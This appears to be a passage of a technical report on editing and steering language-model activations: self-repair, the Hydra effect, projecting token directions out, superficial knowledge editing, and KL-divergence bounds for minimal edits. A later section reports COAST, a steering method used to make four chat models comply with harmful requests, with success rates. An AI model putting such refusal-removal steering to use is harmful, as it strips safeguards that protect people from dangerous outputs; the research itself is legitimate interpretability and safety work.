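Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tracked one kind of suppression during training. Their test sentences resembled "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model has to lower the probability of "John", the name that appears twice.

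Early in training, Pythia models gave the repeated name a higher probability than the right name. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, the model with 160 million parameters gave the repeated name 2.4% and the right name 1.2%. It ranked the right name higher in only 32% of prompts, which is worse than guessing. Its average loss on general text fell throughout this period, so the problem was not visible in the loss. Accuracy dipped in the same way in nine further training runs of this model.

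The researchers traced the dip to attention heads that copy the repeated name, which started working before the head that later lowers its logit. At step 2,000, the suppressing head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the name and directly lowered the name's logit by only 0.03. By step 3,000, it gave that mention 85% of its attention. In the fully trained model, it gives 93% and directly lowers the logit by 6.2.

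Dahiya and Blondin then copied the head's final parameters into the early model and changed nothing else. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and the final preference for the right name. The same change closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model. When the researchers replaced the head's output with an average in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, the model still chose the right name in 78% of prompts, so other components also contribute. The researchers don't know why copying develops first.

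The same intervention can therefore help at one stage of training and do harm at another. Replacing the hidden state at the second mention of the name moved the difference between the two names' logits towards the right name by 0.95 at step 2,000, but towards the wrong name by 4.1 in the fully trained model. Related reversals occurred in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo, though not necessarily through the same mechanism. Developers who keep training a model after editing it can't assume that the edit will keep its original effect.

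## How later layers respond to an edit

An edit in the middle of a model changes the target's logit by two routes. The altered vector stays in the residual stream until it reaches the unembedding matrix, which produces the edit's direct effect. The layers in between also take the altered stream as input, so their outputs change too. The two routes together give the total effect, which determines how likely the target becomes.

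Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} ,$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in a token's logit when the whole model runs, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the edited component's direct effect. To calculate a direct effect, one holds every other component and the final normalisation scale at their original values. Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to a logit, but removing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss. If the logit had fallen by more than 0.5, the later layers would have added to the damage.

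Self-repair counteracts attempts to suppress a token. REVS accounts for some of it by processing the text again before editing each layer. Output Vector Editing updates the feed-forward layer it estimates matters most for the target, so any later layers can still offset the change.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that each required a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the last-position output of one attention layer or feed-forward block at a time with its output for other prompts. They then measured how this changed the later layers' direct effects on the original top token.

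"The Hydra Effect" reports an example in which removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the token's logit much more than before. The other attention layers hardly changed. For removals in the middle layers, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Some of this restoration came from late feed-forward blocks, which often lower the leading token's logit. When the researchers removed an attention layer that promoted the token, these blocks lowered its logit less. Suppose an early component adds 10 to a logit and a late block responds by subtracting 7. Removing the early component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 3, even though no other component has taken over the removed component's role. For removals at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the restoration came from this weaker suppression.

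It is unclear why models do this. Earlier researchers suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

The 70% restoration by later layers was measured by replacing whole layers in one model on factual prompts, so it is a poor guide to how much of a smaller edit would survive. If later layers did restore 70% of a token edit, lowering the target's logit by 3 would take an edit that directly lowers it by 10. The larger edit would also change other tokens' logits more, and later layers might not restore those logits in the same proportion.

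### Single heads and the final normalisation

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models while the models read ordinary text. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied enormously from token to token, sometimes leaving the logit higher than before the removal.

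The final normalisation causes part of this. Removing a head's output usually shortens the hidden state, so the normalisation enlarges what remains. If the scale changes from $S$ to $S'$ and no later component responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE} .$$

Suppose a token has a logit of 15, measured from the average logit, and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The formula for self-repair then gives 0.29, even though no later layer has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that normalisation offset 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers.

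This kind of repair restores much less of the token's probability than of its logit, because the normalisation enlarges the other logits too. If the main competitor has a logit of 13, it rises to 13.26, so the token's lead falls from 2 to 1.53, compared with 1.50 without the rescaling. Measurements of how much of a suppression edit's effect remains should therefore compare the target with its main alternatives as well as with the average token.

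A small number of neurons in the last feed-forward layer also contributed heavily to self-repair. In Llama 7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons lowered the token's logit less after the head was removed, much as suppression neurons would. But the neurons involved differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens, so editing a fixed handful of neurons is unlikely to prevent self-repair.

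### Keeping a direction out of the stream

Projecting out a token's direction once can fail even without self-repair, because later layers may write along that direction anyway. Suppose the state is (3, 4), the unwanted direction is (1, 0), and the next block adds (2, 1). Projecting before the block changes the state to (0, 4), and the block then changes it to (2, 5). The unwanted component is now 2, compared with 5 in the unedited model.

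Repeating the projection after every write keeps the component at zero. The same result is possible by editing the weights. Let $\hat v$ be the direction scaled to length 1 and $P = I - \hat v \hat v^\top$ the matrix that projects it out. If a block computes activations $a$ and writes $Wa$ to a state $h$ that already has no component along $\hat v$, projecting after the write gives

$$P(h + Wa) = Ph + PWa = h + PWa .$$

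Replacing $W$ with $PW$ therefore gives exactly the same state. The input vectors of the tokens, and any biases and position vectors that the model adds to the stream, must also be multiplied by $P$. The two versions then have the same hidden states from the first layer onward, and so the same output and side effects.

The equivalence holds only if the direction is the same at every layer and the projection follows every write to the stream, including the write between attention and the feed-forward block. It also fails if the model rescales each coordinate of a block's output separately before adding it to the stream, unless the projection comes after the rescaling.

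Suppose $\hat v$ is the direction of the target token's output vector. If we ignore normalisation, keeping the hidden state's component along $\hat v$ at zero makes the target's logit zero in every context. This lowers the logit where it was positive but raises it where it was negative, so the edit doesn't always suppress the token.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used repeated projection on Llama 3.3 70B. The model had asked for clarification instead of answering in 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise. Using half of the requests, Jalal-Kamali took the average state at layer 40 when the model had asked for clarification and subtracted the average when it had answered. Jalal-Kamali then projected the resulting direction out at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other half, and repeated the procedure with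 the halves swapped.

| Requests used for testing | Clarification without an edit | After removing the direction | After removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of 50 | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second set of 50 | 23 | 5 | 23 |

Removing the random direction altered the text of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses but hardly affected how often the model asked for clarification. As in the Minerva experiment, this control disturbs the model less than the real edit. This is still good evidence that the direction matters for this behaviour, because the two halves produced similar directions (cosine similarity 0.82) and removing either one reduced it. Jalal-Kamali projected at every layer because later layers could otherwise rewrite the component, but didn't test projection at a single layer, so we can't tell how much the repetition helped.

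### A different direction at every layer

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction in each of 25 open models that separates sentences about pain from similar sentences without pain. When they projected one such direction out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, the component along it fell to zero at every layer. When they instead removed a different direction at each layer, the measured component fell by only about 40%. They attribute this to a mismatch between the directions they removed and the direction they measured. If a vector lies entirely along one direction, removing another direction with cosine similarity $c$ leaves $1 - c^2$ of the original component, so a 40% fall would correspond to a similarity of about 0.63.

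The Jacobian lens gives each token a different direction at every layer. If someone removed only each layer's own direction from that layer's weights, an early layer could still write along the direction that represents the token ten layers later. Tagliabue and colleagues combined the directions from a band of layers and removed the main ones from all writing matrices, which brought the component along those directions close to zero. However, each additional direction removes more of whatever else the model stores there.

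Even when an edit reduces a component to zero, the output may not change. The researchers gave the edited models 100 conversations in which a user insulted or manipulated the model, and 24 of the 25 models answered essentially as they had before the edit. The unedited models had expressed no distress in these conversations, so there was little for the edit to remove.

### Edited facts that come back

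Later attention layers can also restore an answer that a weight edit has removed. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. For example, they edited a model to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The edit worked on the prompt "The President of the United States is", but when they added the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before that prompt, the model answered "Joe Biden".

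The study of superficial editing tested seven editing methods on Llama 3 8B, including AlphaEdit and MEMIT. AlphaEdit succeeded on 100% of ordinary prompts. When a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came before the prompt, the model gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases after AlphaEdit and 52.7% after MEMIT. When a question like the one about Biden came first, the model gave the old answer in 29 to 41% of cases, depending on the method. The test set included only cases that met the definition of superficial editing, so these rates probably overstate how often the old answer would return in normal use.

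To find the causes, the researchers copied hidden states from the run with the added text into the run without it, and found that two positions mattered. At the last token of the subject (here "United States"), the added text weakened the new answer in the early layers, but the old answer did not build up there. At the last token of the prompt, the old answer overtook the new one in the later layers, where certain attention heads brought it in. Switching off those heads after edits with ROME, a method related to MEMIT, lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

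Xie and colleagues conclude that these attention heads contain the original knowledge. However, all three kinds of added text name the old answer, so heads that copy words from the prompt could produce much the same result. Their experiments don't clearly separate the two explanations. Either mechanism would be a problem for suppressing a token, because an edit to feed-forward neurons leaves the attention heads' weights unchanged, and a user who mentions the word may bring it back.

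The researchers found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 3B after training meant to make it forget certain information. They removed the 10% of directions in the responsible heads' output that contributed most to the supposedly forgotten answer. This lowered the answer's probability from 54% to 29%.

### How long a steering vector keeps working

Later layers might quickly turn a steering vector into other vectors that no longer depend on it, or its effect on the output might depend on it remaining in the residual stream. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. The subtraction left in place everything the layers in between had added in response to the vector.

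They built the vectors from the outputs of attention heads on prompts with examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They then added each vector to prompts whose examples had wrong answers. In all 14 cases with a clear steering effect, subtracting the vector early removed the task-specific part of the effect. Much of that part survived only when they subtracted the vector at blocks 22 to 24 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, or blocks 18 to 25 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The effect therefore depended on the vector itself for most of each model's depth.

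In the two settings that the researchers examined most closely, these vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in the state when the examples had the right answers. When the researchers shortened the vectors to that typical length, they had almost no effect. Vectors as long as the originals may also distort how the layers in between process the text, so the result may not apply to smaller edits.

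Small edits can have lasting effects when later layers use the edited information. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed part of the hidden state at one of these written states but left the text as it was. The model calculated the next step from the altered state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When the model wrote the sequence itself, the change often carried through to later steps. A token edit could similarly cause side effects well beyond the edited position if the model uses that token's direction in a calculation.

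### The order of combined edits

If someone suppresses a word by removing its direction and also adds a steering vector to change the model's style, the order of the two edits changes the result when the vector has a component along the word's direction. Suppose the state is (3, 4), the word's direction is (1, 0) and the steering vector is (1, 1). Removing the direction first gives (0, 4), and adding the vector then gives (1, 5). Adding the vector first gives (4, 5), and removing the direction then gives (0, 5).

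For a steering vector $s$, the two results differ by

$$(Ph + s) - P(h + s) = s - Ps = (s \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v .$$

The order of steering and projection changes the result by the same amount regardless of the hidden state. Steering last puts some of the word's direction back, while projecting last removes the part of the steering vector that lies along that direction. The order makes no difference if the steering vector is perpendicular to the word's direction.

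A simple solution is to remove the word's direction from the steering vector beforehand. In the example, this turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), and both orders then give (0, 5). However, the steering vector loses whatever that component contributed to the style.

This works only when both edits apply to the same state. If the steering comes several layers before the projection, the layers in between can respond by writing along the word's direction, and the projection removes that too. Experiments by Shih and colleagues suggest that such a projection can also weaken the steering, since the steering's effect depended on the added vector until late in the model. If the steering comes after the projection, later layers can respond by writing the word's direction back. Repeating the projection after every later write prevents this.

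When someone suppresses a list of words, the projections can also interfere with each other. Suppose a second word has the direction (1, 1). Removing (1, 0) from (3, 4) and then removing (1, 1) gives (−2, 2), which has a component along the first word's direction again, now with the opposite sign. The reverse order gives (0, 0.5), which still has a component along the second word's direction. Removing both components requires projecting out the whole plane that the two directions span, which in this two-dimensional example leaves the zero vector.

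### Turning steering into weight edits

A constant steering vector can be built into the weights by adding it to the bias of a block's output. This gives exactly the same state as adding it to the residual stream after that block at every position, so the vector is still applied equally to every text.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, instead use the steering vector to decide which attention heads and neurons to change, and by how much. For a component with output matrix $W_i$ and average input $\mu_i$, they first calculate

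$$g_i = \cos(s, W_i \mu_i) ,$$

which measures how closely the component's average output points along the steering vector. Here $s$ comes from the same layer as the component, and from attention or the feed-forward block accordingly. The change in the weights is

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\, \hat s\, \hat k_i^\top ,$$

where $\hat s$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1 and $\hat k_i$ is $W_i^\top s$ scaled to length 1. If $|g_i|$ is no larger than a threshold $\theta$, the component stays unchanged. Otherwise $\lambda_i$ takes the sign of $g_i$ and has the size

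$$|\lambda_i| = \frac{|g_i| - \theta}{\rho - \theta} .$$

A higher $\theta$ means that fewer components change, and a higher $\rho$ makes the edits smaller.

For a single neuron, $W_i$ is its output vector. With $\rho = 0.4$ and $\theta = 0.2$, a neuron with $g_i = 0.1$ stays unchanged because its score is below the threshold. If $g_i$ is 0.3 or −0.3 and the neuron's average activation is positive, its output vector moves by 0.5 along the steering direction. This strengthens any contribution the neuron already made in that direction or weakens its contribution against it. The effect is proportional to the neuron's activation, whereas an ordinary steering vector has the same size everywhere.

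Sun and colleagues used the method to make models refuse harmful requests, prefer true answers and reason more briefly. They compared it with three steering methods while holding performance on other tasks roughly equal. They report that it beat the best of these methods on average by 17.2% for refusals, 9.8% for truthfulness and 12.2% for the reduction in reasoning length, though one steering method came close on refusals in Mistral 7B. The edits for refusals and truthfulness fell mainly on a few attention heads, while shorter reasoning required changes to many neurons across the layers.

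A steering vector that points away from a word's direction could be used to suppress that word, but none of these tests targeted a single word. The researchers measured side effects with averages over mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, and similarly broad measures missed most of the same-token damage from Output Vector Editing. Steer2Edit calculates all its changes at once from the unedited model's average activations, so it doesn't account for self-repair.

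## Choosing the smallest edit and bounding its effect

The final state, after normalisation and just before the unembedding matrix, is the easiest place to work out which edit suppresses a token with the smallest side effects and how large those side effects can become, because no later layers respond to the edit.

### The cost of a small edit

Suppose we add a vector $u$ to the final state. The logits then change by $\delta = Wu$, where $W$ is the unembedding matrix. If token $t$ had probability $p_t$ before the edit, then

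$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{before}, \text{after}) = \log \sum_t p_t e^{\delta_t} - \sum_t p_t \delta_t .$$

When the changes are small, the first term is roughly the average of $\delta$ plus half its variance, with each token weighted by its probability. The second term cancels the average, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \mathrm{Var}_p(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top F u , \qquad F = W^\top \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\right) W .$$

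The Fisher matrix $F$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors when we draw tokens from the model's prediction. Entesari and colleagues derive the same result for KL(after, before), so the order of the arguments matters only for larger edits.

The earlier example with four tokens shows how far the approximation can be trusted. Its edit moved the state from (2, 1) to (0, 1), which changed the logits of "doctor", "nurse", "gravel" and "of" by −2, −1.6, 2 and 0. The table compares that edit with one a tenth as long. The last two rows give limits explained below.

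| Nats | Edit of length 0.2 | Edit of length 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the variance | 0.0011 | 0.11 |
| KL(before, after) | 0.0012 | 0.32 |
| KL(after, before) | 0.0013 | 0.70 |
| A quarter of $\lVert Wu \rVert^2$ | 0.026 | 2.64 |
| Half of $\lVert Wu \rVert^2$ | 0.053 | 5.28 |

The approximation is good for the short edit but far too low for the long one, mainly because of "gravel". Its probability starts below 1%, so it adds little to the initial variance, but the long edit raises it to 24%.

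### Bounds that hold for every prompt

To get a limit that also covers large edits, imagine applying the logit changes gradually, from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$, and let $p_s$ be the distribution along the way. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{before}, \text{after}) = \int_0^1 (1 - s)\, \mathrm{Var}_{p_s}(\delta)\, ds .$$

For KL(after, before), the weight is $s$ instead of $1 - s$. Both weights integrate to one half, so if the variance never exceeds $C$, the divergence in either order is at most $C/2$.

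Entesari and colleagues derive a bound of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Wu \rVert^2$ from the fact that the variance never exceeds $\lVert \delta \rVert^2$, the sum of the squared logit changes. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, halve this bound to $\tfrac{1}{4}\lVert Wu \rVert^2$, because the variance is at most half of $\lVert \delta \rVert^2$.

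*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version of the following proof. A quantity that always lies between $a$ and $b$ has a variance of at most $(b - a)^2/4$. If $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest logit changes, then $(b - a)^2 \le 2(a^2 + b^2) \le 2\lVert \delta \rVert^2$, so the variance is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \delta \rVert^2$. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that this factor of one half can't be reduced, and notes that machine learning papers have often assumed a factor of 1.

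The quarter bound is close to the actual divergence when two tokens share nearly all the probability. In the earlier example, "cup" and "glass" have 50% each, and one logit rises by 1 while the other falls by 1. The bound is 0.5 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.43 or 0.33 nats, depending on the order in which the two distributions are compared.

With a large vocabulary, the bound can be very loose. Suppose an edit changes 50,000 logits by 0.1 each, some up and some down. The squares add up to 500, so the quarter bound is 125 nats. Stopping the proof one step earlier gives a tighter bound, $(b - a)^2/8$, which depends only on the range of the changes. In this example it is 0.005 nats. For the long edit in the table, it is 2 nats instead of 2.64.

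None of these limits depends on the prompt, so the same limits apply to a fixed vector $u$ on every text. No edit that suppresses a token strongly can have a small limit. If the target's logit falls by 5 and some other token's stays the same, the range is at least 5 and the limit at least 3.1 nats. The actual change can also be large. Even a pure penalty of 5 has a KL(before, after) of 2.4 nats in a context where the target had a probability of 81%. Such an edit can only have a small KL on average, over texts where the target and the other affected tokens were already unlikely.

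### One formula for several edits

Suppose we want to lower the target's logit by $b$ at the smallest cost, and measure the cost by $\tfrac{1}{2} u^\top M u$ for some symmetric, positive definite matrix $M$. With the condition $w_t \cdot u = -b$, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives $Mu = \lambda w_t$ for some number $\lambda$, and therefore

$$u = -b\, \frac{M^{-1} w_t}{w_t^\top M^{-1} w_t} .$$

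The edit always points along $M^{-1} w_t$, and the methods differ only in the matrix $M$. *FishBack* (2026) already writes steering in this general form. This report also places the neuron edits of REVS and Output Vector Editing in the same family and compares the three matrices below. Neither the grouping nor the comparison comes from those papers.

If $M$ is the identity matrix, the formula minimizes the length of the edit and gives the plain edit along the target's vector. If $M = W^\top W$, it minimizes the total squared change in the logits and gives the least-squares direction that both neuron-editing methods use. To protect ordinary text, we can take $M$ to be the Fisher matrix averaged over many states from such text. The formula then minimizes an approximation of the average KL divergence on that text.

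The least-squares choice is closely related to the Fisher matrix $F$, which would equal $W^\top W$ divided by the vocabulary size if every token were equally probable and the token vectors averaged to zero. Least squares therefore limits the edit's side effects on hypothetical text in which every token is equally likely.

The four-token model shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the state is (2, 1) in medical text, as before, and (−2, −2) in ordinary text, where "gravel" and "of" each have a probability of 49%. All three edits lower the logit of "doctor" by exactly 2. The third uses the Fisher matrix of the ordinary text as $M$.

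| Choice of $M$ | Edit | Medical text: doctor, nurse, gravel, of | KL(before, after) | Ordinary text: gravel, of | KL(before, after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | | 44%, 53%, 1%, 2% | | 49%, 49% | |
| Identity | (−2, 0) | 24%, 43%, 24%, 9% | 0.32 | 88%, 12% | 0.46 |
| $W^\top W$ | (−2, 0.71) | 20%, 56%, 20%, 4% | 0.27 | 94%, 6% | 0.74 |
| Fisher matrix | (−2, −1.85) | 20%, 12%, 20%, 47% | 1.03 | 54%, 46% | 0.04 |

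The Fisher edit hardly changes the ordinary text, because it raises "gravel" and "of" by almost the same amount. In the medical text, it does the most damage of the three edits and makes "of" the most likely word. If medical text needs protection too, the average has to include it. This example has only two dimensions, which leaves little room for a compromise, but a real model has thousands.

A shift shared by all tokens' logits has zero size under the Fisher matrix, so the smallest edit that lowers the target's logit may lower its competitors' logits too. To lower the target's probability instead, one can replace $w_t$ in the formula with $w_t - \sum_j p_j w_j$, the gradient of the target's log-probability in the context where that probability should fall.

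The other problem is that a Fisher matrix can be close to zero along some directions, especially if it is estimated from few texts, and its inverse then makes the edit very large in those directions. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) therefore uses $(G + \alpha R)^{-1} q$, where $G$ is the Fisher matrix, $q$ is the direction of the desired change, and $R$ is a positive matrix that keeps the step short.

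These formulas count the intended drop as part of the edit's effect. *FishBack* also measures the side effect separately. It leaves out the target tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and calculates the KL divergence between the distributions before and after the edit. A pure penalty of any size scores exactly zero on this measure, while the plain edit in the medical text scores 0.39 nats.

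*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) proves that a related method, dual steering, changes a concept while changing the off-target distribution as little as possible. In the paper's example, adding a plain vector makes the unrelated token "friend" more likely, a side effect that dual steering avoids.

### A Fisher penalty in practice

Entesari and colleagues tested the Fisher matrix in a method called MISVO, which searches for edits that improve a model's answer to one prompt. It gives every position in the answer its own steering vector, added just before the unembedding matrix:

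1. The model writes 16 or 32 answers, and a separate evaluator scores each of them.
2. At each position, the vector moves towards the tokens that appeared in answers with above-average scores.
3. A penalty pulls the vector back. Its gradient is the average Fisher matrix multiplied by the current vector. The first batch of answers, written before any steering, supplies this average.
4. The procedure repeats 16 or 32 times and returns the best answer found along the way.

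The researchers compared MISVO with AISP, an earlier steering method, and with best-of-N sampling, which draws the same number of answers from the unedited model and keeps the best. They tested four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters on general questions and programming problems. MISVO had the highest average score in five of seven settings and tied with best-of-N for the highest in a sixth.

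They also measured how much the edits changed the predictions of LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest model, on 100 prompts. The divergence below is KL(after, before), summed over all positions of answers that the unedited model wrote.

| Method | Score | Length of the edits | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty (MISVO) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on the KL divergence itself | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
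| Penalty on the length of the edits | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | none | none |

The Fisher penalty shortened the edits by 28% and reduced the divergence by 71%. If the divergence depended only on the square of the length, it would have fallen by only about half. This suggests that the penalty also shifted the edits towards directions that cause less divergence for the same length, though the divergence may not grow with the square of the length for edits of this size.

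The comparison with the length penalty is less informative because, at the setting used, that penalty prevented almost all steering. It isn't clear whether the Fisher matrix would give better answers than plain length at the same divergence. The KL penalty should have controlled the divergence most directly, yet it did worse than the Fisher penalty on both measures. This may be because its gradient also includes the effect of early tokens on later ones, and estimates of that part are noisy.

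None of the experiments suppressed a particular word. On general questions, the same evaluator both guided the search and scored the results. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the method took about twice as long per prompt as best-of-N and used three times as much memory.

### Protecting the directions that activations use

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define side effects inside the model instead of at its output. They treat every meaningful feature as a direction $f$ in the hidden state. An edit that changes the state from $h$ to $x$ changes that feature by $f \cdot (x - h)$, and the collateral damage is the average square of this change over all features other than the target:

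$$(x - h)^\top \Sigma\, (x - h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[f f^\top\right] .$$

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the researchers replace $\Sigma$ with the average of $h h^\top$ over 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text. Moving along a direction then counts as a larger edit if ordinary hidden states have large components along it.

Their method, COAST, minimises this damage under two conditions. The state must keep its length (scaled to 1), and its cosine with the target direction $d$ must reach a chosen value. If $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the Lagrange multipliers for these conditions, their solution rearranges to

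$$x - h = -(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\left(\lambda h + \tfrac{\mu}{2} d\right) .$$

Without the length constraint, $\lambda$ is zero and the change points along $\Sigma^{-1} d$, which is the shared form with $M = \Sigma$. If all directions are penalized equally, COAST reduces to Slerp, a method that rotates the state towards or away from $d$.

Nguyen and colleagues used the method to make four chat models comply with harmful requests. They report success rates up to 30% better than those of Angular Steering, which rotates states within a fixed plane. Compared with adding a vector, accuracy on other tasks was up to 20% better at the same success rate. But the comparison with Slerp, which ignores $\Sigma$, shows almost no difference. These are averages over many steering strengths:

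| Model | Success rate: Slerp | Success rate: COAST | Accuracy: Slerp | Accuracy: COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

Each of the six accuracy tests had only 100 questions, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Most of the advantage over adding a vector therefore seems to come from the rotation, which keeps the state's length, rather than the matrix. The researchers also took only one optimisation step from the Slerp solution, which limits how much $\Sigma$ could contribute.

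In Qwen2.5 14B, the collateral damage had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on all six tests (below −0.9 in each case). But the edits varied in strength, and a stronger edit lowers accuracy and increases damage under almost any definition of damage. The length of the edit might therefore have predicted accuracy just as well.

The matrix $\Sigma$ also contains no information about the output. An edit along a direction that rarely appears in ordinary states counts as small under this definition, even if moving along that direction would swap the two most likely tokens.

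### How hard to push

All these formulas give a direction but leave the strength $\alpha$ to the user. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) works out what happens as $\alpha$ grows in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and whose vocabulary is divided into separate concepts. The steering vector is the average state for contexts about one concept minus the average for other contexts.

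In this model, the vector changes the logit of token $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, apart from a shared constant. $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of the token in contexts about the concept minus its average in the others. The log-probability of each token therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \log p_z = M(z) - \mathbb{E}_p[M] ,$$

where the average uses the current, steered probabilities. This average rises steadily with $\alpha$. A token becomes more likely as long as its own $M(z)$ is above the average, and less likely once the average has overtaken it. Most tokens therefore rise to a peak and then fall, and only those with the highest $M(z)$ keep rising.

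The four-token model behaves the same way when we push the state away from "doctor". The probability of "nurse" rises from 53.3% to 54.5% at an edit of length 0.66, then falls to 43.5% at length 2. The probability of "gravel" rises throughout. A test at low strength would suggest that the probability lost by "doctor" goes mainly to its natural replacement, "nurse", which is no longer true at higher strength.

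Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, for small $\alpha$, the model's loss rises by $\alpha^2/2$ times the average variance of $M(z)$. This is the Fisher formula again, because a perfectly trained model's loss increases by exactly KL(before, after). They conclude that steering necessarily makes the model worse overall, but this doesn't follow for an imperfect model, since a small push could also correct an existing error. In eleven real models with up to 8 billion parameters, however, the loss on a million tokens of web text rose as $\alpha$ moved away from zero in either direction.

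At very large strengths, the loss stopped rising, although the quadratic formula predicts that it would keep growing. The final normalisation rescales the state to a fixed size, so a huge steering vector dominates it and the model predicts the same tokens whatever the prompt. When the researchers steered towards joy at a strength of 200, these tokens included "happiness" and "laughter".

### Projection after the last layer

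Projection has no strength setting. For the last state before the final normalisation, we can calculate its effect exactly.

Let $x$ be that state, with $d$ dimensions, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the normalisation's learned weights. Root-mean-square normalisation divides the state by $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{d}$, so the logits are

$$z = \sqrt{d}\; W D\, \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} .$$

Now remove the component along a unit vector $\hat v$, and let $c$ be the cosine between $x$ and $\hat v$. The new state is $x - c \lVert x \rVert \hat v$, and its length is $\lVert x \rVert \sqrt{1 - c^2}$. Inserting both into the formula gives

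$$z' = \frac{z - c\, a}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}} , \qquad a = \sqrt{d}\; W D\, \hat v .$$

The list $a$ contains the logits the model would output if its state pointed exactly along $\hat v$, so it is the same for every text. Projection subtracts $a$, scaled by the cosine, from the logits and then scales them all up by the same factor. When the cosine is negative, the subtraction adds a positive multiple of $a$. If $\hat v$ points along $D w_t$, the target's logit becomes zero, as in the earlier case without normalisation.

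The result is exact except for a tiny constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero. It assumes the model doesn't add offsets to the logits or limit their size.

The edit leaves text unrelated to the target unchanged only where the cosine is close to zero. For small cosines the enlargement hardly matters, and the divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2} c^2\, \mathrm{Var}_p(a)$. Suppose, for illustration, that the pattern has a standard deviation of 5 in some context. A cosine of 1/64, typical of a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, then gives a divergence of 0.003 nats. A cosine of 0.1 gives about 0.125 nats at every such position.

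A token's direction may not behave like a random one. If most hidden states share a common component that overlaps with the direction, their cosine with it differs from zero even in texts unrelated to the token. One remedy is to set each state's component along the direction to the average over ordinary text instead of zero, as Xu did when removing bands of directions. This leaves a state unchanged if its component already equals the average.

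### Whole texts and earlier layers

All these results apply to a single next token after a given text. Over a whole answer, the text that the edited model is continuing soon differs from what the original would have written. Entesari and colleagues prove that the Fisher penalty still has approximately the right gradient for whole texts, but only for small edits and a fixed answer length. Their error bound contains the square root of the vocabulary size, and that square root is over 200 for most models.

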